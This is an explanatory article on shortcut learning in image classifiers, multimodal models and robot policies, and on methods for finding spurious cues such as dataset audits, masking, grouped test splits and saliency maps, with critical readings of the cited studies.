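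Collecting more images doesn't necessarily weaken such links. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the much larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression traces. Both associations are weak and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison is less convincing than the controlled experiments.

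The effect is also fairly small for an ordinary network. With a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, switching from helpful to misleading compression changed accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the same switch with image resizing changed it by 4.2. Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training reduced these figures to 1.4 and 1.8, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Training an encoder on images alone usually involves similar alterations, which may be why these encoders were the least affected in the 2025 study.

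### The dispute about CLIP

CLIP can label a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on ImageNet pictures with strong and weak spurious cues. CLIP became significantly less robust when the researchers fitted a final linear layer to ImageNet's labels, even though they left the encoder unchanged. The encoder's output describes both the object and the background, and the fitted layer determines how much each counts. If the station fitted such a layer to its 1,000 photographs, the result could depend on the poster even if CLIP's training images were varied.

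*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports a test in which CLIP, without a fitted layer, had to tell crabs from spiders. It was right on only about 42 per cent of spiders on a beach, which is worse than chance. But the researchers designed the task to provoke this error, and the figure is for the hardest group of images.

*From What to How* (2025) is more favourable, finding that CLIP is more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers are, and that larger versions do better. Ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and text in the image caused CLIP more trouble than spurious cues did. The comparison may overstate CLIP's advantage, because some of the cues came from a list of 50 that other researchers had already found in ImageNet, and CLIP was trained on different data.

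These results are compatible, since a model can rely on backgrounds less than older classifiers do and still get most spiders on beaches wrong. CLIP does encode the background. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to find the parts of a large CLIP model that encode background or location, and switches them off to make the model more robust on Waterbirds.

### Questions about pictures

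Chatbots that accept images can answer almost any question about them, so there is no single cue to test. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, so started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. They used GPT-4o to screen these errors for misleading cues, which left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In a typical case, someone holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

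To check that the cue was responsible, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without it for each case, keeping the question and right answer the same. They kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower with the cue, which left 124 cases. The finished test, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions, with one about the original photograph and ten about the generated pictures with the cue for each case.

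This check is looser than a counterfactual edit because the image generator redraws the whole scene. Thirty points is also only three pictures out of ten, so with 194 candidates and three models, a few patterns may have passed by chance.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including these seven:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
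| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On the original photographs, all 15 models scored below 40.7 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test includes only photographs that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models probably tend to get the same questions wrong. The generated pictures are better evidence, especially for o3 and o4-mini, which were not used to choose the patterns. Those two models got about half of the questions on generated pictures right, compared with more than 80 per cent of the ordinary ones. However, the two sets contain different questions, so the cue may not account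 for the whole gap.

The 124 selected patterns amount to about 1 per cent of GPT-4o's mistakes, which gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed cases, but there is no evidence here that misleading cues caused most of its mistakes.

Warning GPT-4o about such cues raised its score on the original photographs from 16 to 42 per cent. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small dataset, raised scores more. The researchers fine-tuned two models on generated pictures of some patterns and tested them on photographs of different patterns. Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent and Llama 3.2 11B from 41.6 to 80.0 per cent. But on ordinary questions, Qwen fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent and Llama from 73.4 to 56.8 per cent.

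Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that they normally rely on shortcuts for some of their accuracy. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to avoid whichever answer the misleading cue suggests, because that answer is always wrong in the fine-tuning pictures. This would help on SpuriVerse and hurt elsewhere. After fine-tuning that also included ordinary questions, Qwen scored 64.8 per cent on the photographs and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions, which fits either explanation.

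All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones.

### High scores without the image

A newer model's high score on a standard image test wouldn't show that it had overcome the problem, because it may be able to answer the questions without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study from Stanford University, tested models on questions about images with the images removed. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy across six tests. Models often described details of the missing picture without expressing doubt. With the extra instructions common in such tests, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

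Without an image, the model must be using the wording of the question, the answer options and general knowledge as a shortcut, rather than a visual cue such as the poster. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the large models and, on average, human radiologists.

Some of the 70 to 80 per cent comes from lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that normally scores 70 per cent would keep over a third of its score by guessing. The models also use the image for some questions. The researchers removed every question that any of three models could answer without its image, which was about three-quarters of the questions in three tests. On the remaining questions from one test, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, but on those from another, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed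 at about 68 per cent.

The question's wording is less of a concern in how Yang and colleagues chose their patterns. They asked the same question about the pictures with and without the cue, so the wording can't explain why a model did worse on one set.

### Robots that follow the scene

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many recent policies start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn from recorded demonstrations. Large robot collections combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own camera positions, furniture and tasks. A policy can therefore identify the laboratory from the view and narrow down the task, so it can learn to reproduce the demonstrations while relying less on the instruction.

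Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, derive the strength of this link for two laboratories with no views or tasks in common:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C measures the variety within the laboratories, in bits, by adding the variety of views and the variety of tasks for each. If each laboratory has one view and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the view completely determines the task. If each instead has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, in every combination, each of the four terms is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link is 1/3. The view still reveals the laboratory, which rules out half the tasks. To remove the link, the laboratories would need to record the same tasks or use the same views.

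A crossing test shows whether a policy has learned to associate a viewpoint with a task. Researchers train the policy on one task from viewpoint A and a second task from viewpoint B, then test it with the viewpoints swapped. A policy that relies on the viewpoint does the other task instead of the one it was told to do.

Xing and colleagues ran this test on a real robot arm with π0, a policy pretrained on a large robot dataset. After fine-tuning on two such pairings, it succeeded in only 20 per cent of swapped trials. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. But in a simulation, another policy's success on new pairings fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own.

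Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested six policies in simulation, using two tasks with very different camera angles.

| Policy | Success on trained pairings | Success on swapped pairings | Swapped trials in which it attempted the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
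| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is needed because a policy can fail a swapped trial without taking the shortcut. SmolVLA succeeded only 10 per cent of the time but never attempted the wrong task. All six policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. SmolVLA-V1, which differs from SmolVLA in using an older model for images and text, attempted the wrong task in nearly half of the swapped trials, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

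The policies can learn to follow the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues changed the training to make the task harder to identify from the image features, and π0's success on swapped pairings rose from 0 to 48 per cent with almost no loss on the trained ones. The same change worked for π0.5 in only two of three training runs.

A real robot failed more often when a larger cue was added. Its task was to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the side in training, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials with the pairing swapped. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with the side, it attempted the wrong task every time. Each figure comes from a single trained copy of the model, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

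Failure in an altered scene is weaker evidence of a shortcut than failure in a crossing test, which uses only familiar views and tasks. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5's success on a simulated stacking task fell from 94 to 61 per cent with irrelevant objects scattered on the table, but the clutter may simply have confused the policy.

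These crossing tests involve fine-tuning on small collections with a deliberately strong link, so they can't measure how often working robots have the fault. Xing and colleagues give one example from a much larger collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million recordings. In simulation, they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

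## Finding the cue in the data and the test results

A crossing test requires a suspected cue, such as the camera's viewpoint, and engineers with a new dataset often don't have one. They can look for suspected cues using only the images, the labels and the model's answers, and can start before training the model.

### Auditing the records

An audit starts with a table that has one row per image and one column for each recorded detail, such as the camera, day, place and operator. The engineers then check how well each column predicts the label and how well a network can detect the column's value from the image. The day Dietterich's students photographed an insect predicted its class, but this mattered only because the bubbles in the image revealed the day.

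Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turn this into a procedure called G-AUDIT. They call the first quantity utility and the second detectability. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. If half the platform photographs are busy and half are quiet, H(Y) is 1 bit. An attribute that predicts the label correctly 95 per cent of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.71. One that is correct half the time has a utility of 0. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance, since an attribute with many categories will match the labels to some extent by chance.

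To measure detectability, the engineers divide the collection into several parts, set one aside, and train a network on the rest to predict the attribute from the image. They run the network on the part they set aside, then repeat this for each of the other parts, so that every image has a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. Detectability is how much information these predictions give about the recorded values.

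A network might predict the attribute by recognising the disease. If cancer is more common in older patients, for example, signs of cancer help predict age. Where the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign cases, so neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, leaving out images with missing records. The label was malignant or benign.

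| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions pose the most risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same square before giving it to the networks, but the networks could still detect the original size. An audit limited to the patients' characteristics would have missed this.

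These utilities are low. For comparison, a yes-or-no attribute that agrees with an evenly split label 63 per cent of the time has a utility of about 0.05. To estimate how much harm such a weak link could do, the researchers inserted an artificial mark into the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. They trained a classifier on each version and tested it on images where the mark always disagreed with the label. AUC fell by roughly 0.2 when the mark had about the same utility as the year or the image size. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test. The experiment doesn't show that any existing skin-cancer model relies on the year or the camera.

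There is some evidence that this kind of audit finds the cues it should. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version on images with artificial marks and report that it reliably identified even nearly imperceptible ones. But they knew which images had the marks, and there is often no record of which images contain a real cue.

The audit's main weakness is that it tests only the attributes recorded in its table. Drenkow and colleagues argue that it would automatically find cues that others found by hand, including the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. But it could find the drains only if the table had a column for them, and somebody would have to look through the X-rays to fill it in. A recorded attribute can sometimes lead to an unrecorded one, as image size did to the camera, but this depends on luck. A genuine sign of disease would also score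 high on both measures, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a high-scoring cue is spurious.

The station's records might list the camera, the date, the time and the employee who counted. There is only one camera, so that column is useless. The time would probably predict the head count well because crowds follow the timetable, and the engineers might worry about shadows. But nobody recorded how much of the poster was visible, so the audit would miss the cue that explains about 92 per cent of the variation in the head count.

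### Hiding the subject

The engineers can also check for the cue without any records by hiding the subject in every image, training a model on what is left, and comparing it with the ordinary model. In the platform example, the typical error is 2.9 people with the poster alone and 2.8 with the poster and the people, so including the people barely improves the count.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, ran this check on two collections of skin images. They first blacked out the lesion, then hid its outline under a black box, and finally enlarged the box to cover about 70 per cent of the picture. They trained and tested a network on each version. Even with the largest boxes, the networks did much better than chance, with an AUC above 0.67. On completely black images, AUC was 0.50, the level expected by chance.

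The paper emphasises that 0.67 is what 157 dermatologists achieved on complete images, but they judged a different set of pictures, so the comparison with chance is more useful. The boxes may also have leaked some information, because a lesion too big for the standard box got a bigger one, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless lesions.

Leaks like this would be hard to avoid at the station. Blacking out every passenger would leave passenger-shaped holes in the poster, and a network could estimate the count from them. A good score would still show that the network didn't need visible heads to do so.

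Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used 93,203 chest X-rays. With a box over the lungs, networks still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. The researchers also trained a simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Its AUC was 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were also using other information from outside the box. Some of that information could be legitimate, because fluid can be visible beyond the box.

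The same check gave a more reassuring result for networks trained to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, compared with 0.68 for complete photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone. These scores are roughly what we would expect if the networks relied on the disc.

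In the spring of 2020, this check exposed a problem with studies that claimed to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020) describes a network that could identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, even with the centre of the image blacked out. Most studies took all their COVID-19 images from a single collection, so their networks could have been recognising the collection instead of the disease. The paper recommends publishing a baseline from blacked-out images alongside results on that collection.

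In a simpler version, described in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), Model and Shamir cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image in several standard object collections. Classifiers trained on the patches did better than chance on every collection. Beating chance is a modest result, but a blank patch should contain no information about the object.

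A model trained on masked images can show that the background contains a usable cue, but not that the ordinary model uses it. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), networks trained with a box over the lesion lost 10 to 11 per cent of their performance when the researchers replaced the background with a uniform one, while networks trained on complete images lost under 5 per cent. Hiding the lesion had evidently made the networks depend more on the background.

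Engineers can test the ordinary model by running it on masked images without retraining it. Sourget and colleagues did this with their X-ray networks, which did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. *Global Saliency* (2019) describes erasing everything except the ink from photographs of marked skin lesions. One network gave the same answer as before for 52 per cent of them. A second network, trained on a collection designed to remove the link between ink and diagnosis, switched to "Other" for 79 per cent. The 52 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because a network that gives its most common answer to any nearly blank picture would also keep many of its answers.

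Hiding the subject also hides any cue that lies on it, such as ink drawn across a mole. Keeping the subject and hiding everything else doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that networks trained on one collection did just as well after the researchers masked everything outside the lungs. The researchers attribute this to differences in contrast and noise, which affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* found that cropping to the lungs didn't remove cues to the image's source either. One possible explanation it gives is that a hospital may reserve one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward.

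### Splitting by camera, day or site

Engineers can assign all the images from one camera, day or site to either the training set or the test set, instead of splitting the images at random. An audit can help them choose which split to try first. For the ISIC images, that would be a split by year or image size.

The COVID-19 study with the masked X-rays shows that a score from a single collection can be misleading. The researchers trained four network designs on each of two collections and measured recall, the share of COVID-19 cases that a network finds.

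| Training collection | Recall on the same collection | Recall on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDxB8 | 0.80 to 0.87 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| BIMCV | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.69 |

The networks trained on BIMCV had lower scores in the first column, but those scores held up on the other collection, so they better predicted how the networks would do elsewhere. An engineer who saw only the first column would choose a network trained on COVIDxB8.

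Pathologists also have reason to split their data by hospital. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes research in which models could easily identify which institution had submitted a tissue image and used this as a shortcut to predict patient outcomes. If images from one hospital appear in both the training and test sets, the shortcut raises the test score.

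A split can introduce other differences. If the station tests only on Sundays, both the day and the crowds will differ. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing each subset with the whole test set to find unexpected differences. For instance, the type of slide scanner shouldn't vary with the patient's age, though the mix of diagnoses may.

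The engineers can't split the data by camera because the station has only one, and splitting by day would put the same poster in both the training and test sets. They would need photographs from another platform. Some of these should show no people, because every person counted in an empty scene is a mistake. An empty platform with the old poster fully visible wouldn't reveal the problem, because the linear model reports only 1.5 people there, but it reports 44 when the wall is bare.

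Splitting by site misses cues that work the same way at every site, such as the chest drains. Even when a model's score falls at a new site, the split doesn't identify the cue, because the patients, equipment and labels may all have changed.

### Scoring each group separately

A model can have a good average score and still fail on one group, as happened on Waterbirds. Engineers can check for this by scoring each group separately, using the attributes flagged in the audit to define the groups, and comparing the results with a simple baseline.

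Researchers led from the University of Warwick looked for a spurious cue in models that predict a tumour's molecular traits from microscope images of tissue (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*). Such predictions could be faster and cheaper than laboratory tests. The suspected cue, the tumour's grade, is visible in the tissue itself. Pathologists grade a tumour by how abnormal it looks, and some mutations are more common in high-grade tumours, so a model could learn to recognise the grade and use it to guess the mutation.

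The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* gives AUCs for two models that predicted mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial tumours. One model predicted a single trait and the other predicted several at once. Both were built on TITAN, which was pretrained on 330,000 tissue slides.

| Test images | One trait | Several traits |
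|---|---|---|
| Original collection, all tumours | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Original collection, high-grade only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Outside collection, all tumours | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Outside collection, high-grade only | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Within the high-grade group, the models lost accuracy on both collections. Some loss is expected because grade no longer helps to rank the patients. Some loss is also expected when models are scored one hospital at a time, as Zech and colleagues did. On the outside collection, the single-trait model added almost nothing for a doctor who already knows the grade.

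Among high-grade tumours, an older type of model had an AUC for TP53 of 0.70 in the original collection but 0.36, which is worse than chance, in the outside one. Dawood and colleagues think this happened because the link between grade and TP53 differs between the collections. That difference could explain a loss of accuracy across all tumours, but it less convincingly explains a reversed ranking among tumours that are all high-grade. Another linked trait may have been involved, or the group may have been small.

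According to the University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80 per cent on certain tasks, compared with about 75 per cent for a prediction based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. The release calls these accuracy scores, but the study measured AUC, so the figures are probably AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. Without the grade-only baseline, a reader might credit the model with the whole 0.80.

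One reviewer suggested that differences between groups of patients might explain the results. Dawood and colleagues repeated the breast-cancer analysis on 717 White patients and found the same pattern. For the oestrogen receptor, which affects treatment, AUC was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours. Another reviewer asked whether the fault was specific to the chosen models, so the team added the models based on TITAN. Similar results from several designs suggest that the links in the data are the main cause.

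Grade is a real property of the tumour, so a model that relies on it isn't making the same kind of mistake as one that relies on a ruler. The harm depends on how doctors use the prediction. In colorectal cancer, a mutation in the gene BRAF often occurs together with a trait called microsatellite instability. Doctors treat the two with different drugs, so a model that can't distinguish them could lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which patients to test first.

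This check is imprecise when groups are small. About 10 of the station's 200 test photographs are conflicting images. If the classifier gets four of them right, its true accuracy on such images could plausibly be from about 17 to 69 per cent. Dividing the photographs further, by day and then by hour, makes the groups even smaller. The check also covers only the groups that engineers have thought to define.

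### Searching for groups nobody has defined

Several methods look for failing groups automatically. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained model such as CLIP to find clusters of similar test images on which the tested model makes similar mistakes. It can also use CLIP to suggest a phrase describing each cluster. The engineers need the labels and the model's answers, but they don't need a record of which images contain the cue.

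The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had built, each with a known failing group. Domino found the group in 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. If Domino finds no failing group, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) first increases a model's reliance on shortcuts by training it with strong regularisation, which pushes it towards the simplest rule that fits most of the images. If that rule is a shortcut, the model will fail more clearly on the images that conflict with it, making them easier to group. A method by Kim and colleagues (2024) generates captions for the images that a classifier gets wrong and looks for recurring words. A word like "beach" in the captions of misclassified cows would be easy to interpret, but captions are unlikely to mention image compression or the make of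 a scanner.

In the station example, such a method might group the photographs in which a large crowd stands at one end of the platform. Its description of the group would probably mention the crowd but not the poster, so an engineer would still have to work out why the model fails on those photographs. The method might not find the group at all, because the test set has only about 10 conflicting photographs. If the crowd had always spread out evenly, there would be no such photographs, and the engineers would have to take new ones with the poster covered.

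## Finding the cue by examining the trained model

The engineers can also examine the trained model to see which parts of a photograph its answers depend on. Heat maps mark those parts automatically, so they may point to a cue that nobody suspected. Editing a photograph and running the model again is a more direct test, but the engineers have to decide what to edit.

### How heat maps work

The simplest heat maps use gradients. Training calculates how each weight affects the error, and a similar calculation gives the effect of a small change to each pixel on the model's answer. If x is the photograph and S is the answer, the map is

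map = ∂S/∂x

and the brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would matter most. Those pixels are not always the ones that produced the answer. If a classifier is already certain that a picture shows a horse, a slight change to the horse may have no effect, so the horse would be dark on the map. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients as the photograph fades in from a blank image.

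Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method of the same name that gives coarser maps. By its last layers, a convolutional network has turned the photograph into a stack of small grids, each of which records where some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives every grid A a weight α, which is the average gradient of the answer y over the grid's squares, and then adds the grids together:

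α = average of ∂y/∂A over the grid

map = ReLU(Σ α × A)

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only the regions that raise the answer. The map was 14 by 14 squares in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe.

The ReLU could hide the fault in a crowd counter. Suppose one grid responds to heads and another to the visible part of the poster. The count falls as more of the poster shows, so the poster grid has a negative weight. The map would be faint on the passengers and blank on the poster, which might reassure the engineers. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradient, and this version would highlight the poster.

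Another approach is to cover parts of the picture and see what happens to the answer. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with a grey square, to find out whether a classifier was recognising the object or using its surroundings. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. Run the model on the whole picture and record its output, p.
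2. Cover one patch, run the model again and record the new output, p′.
3. Add 1 − p′/p to the map at the covered patch.
4. Repeat for the other patches, then rescale the map.

With 10 people on the platform, the linear model predicts about 10.8. A patch over 5 per cent of the poster raises the count by 0.847 × 5, or 4.2, so its score is 1 − 15/10.8 = −0.39. A patch that exactly covers one passenger in front of the poster hides no more of the poster, so it lowers the count by only 0.08 and scores 0.007. The poster would show up clearly on the map, as long as the software displays negative values.

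Covering patches is slow because each patch needs a separate run, but it measures real changes in the model's output, so Selvaraju and colleagues used it to check Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the patch-covering maps and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, scored 0.168. Grad-CAM did better than the methods it was compared with, but its low correlation suggests that two reasonable methods can give different results for the same picture and network.

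LIME also hides parts of the picture, but it hides several at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it works. Software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out a random selection of them, and records the model's answer. After doing this many times, it fits a simple linear model g to the answers, with one weight per patch, by minimising

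Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered picture, f(z) is the original model's output for it, and π(z) is larger the more z resembles the original picture. The fit allows only a few patches to have nonzero weights, and those patches are the explanation. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but in 2016 it took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. The explanation is local, meaning it describes how the model behaves on this picture and slight variations of it.

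All these maps work only if the cue is in a particular place. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because it is sepia, which no selection of patches could explain. JPEG compression and the inverted colours of the emergency department's X-rays would cause the same difficulty.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

To test whether LIME helps people notice a fault in a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

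The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

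| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change for such a small group, and the explanations probably caused most of it. But the study had no comparison group that saw the photographs again without the explanations, and answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. The cue was also easy to find. Snow is visible and has a name, two of the ten photographs conflicted with it, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without help.

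Selvaraju and colleagues describe a less contrived case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same source but scored only 82 per cent on a later test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and in the pictures 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, the score rose to 90 per cent on a more balanced test. The improvement supports the explanation that the network had relied on gender, though the new pictures may have helped in other ways too.

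### The copyright mark on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright mark at the bottom, usually on the left. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that nobody noticed the mark for almost a decade.

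Two classifiers performed almost equally well on horses. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small edge patterns in different areas of the picture, and had an average precision of 80.5 per cent. The other, a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, had an average precision of 81.6 per cent.

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, and each unit passes its share R to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions z:

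share of unit i = Σ over j of (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j) × R of unit j

The values the maps assign to the pixels add up to the original output. For horses, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the corner with the copyright mark.

The researchers first spotted this in individual maps, as Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had in *Analyzing Classifiers* when they used heat maps to look for flaws in the same collection. Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method for grouping them. It computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to one small size, and clusters the ones with similar patterns. A calculation indicates how many clusters are clearly separate, and a person then looks at those.

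SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions. In the other two, it relied on the copyright mark, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy had no information about the mark, so this is good evidence that grouping can find a cue without anyone suspecting it first. A person still had to recognise that relying on the mark, unlike relying on the horse, was a fault.

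Grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the sound one of the two models. The network only accepts square pictures, so the researchers had padded non-square ones by repeating the pixels at the border. On pictures of aeroplanes, the padding is mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

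Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network ignored the copyright mark mainly because it had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from the small PASCAL collection. It also summarised each area of the picture separately, which made a mark in one corner easy to use. This explanation seems plausible, but the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. For example, the researchers trained them on different editions of PASCAL, from 2007 and 2012.

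### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each step. Because this destroys what the network learned, a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal.

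Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It hardly changed those from Guided Backprop or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in a picture and needs no training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", which may be why people found these maps persuasive.

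With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original ones. Someone looking at the map without the signs could easily have missed the difference.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent. These networks classified new pictures no better than chance. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

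Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of vision transformer and found that the maps changed considerably, as they must if they are to explain the model. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't establish that, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

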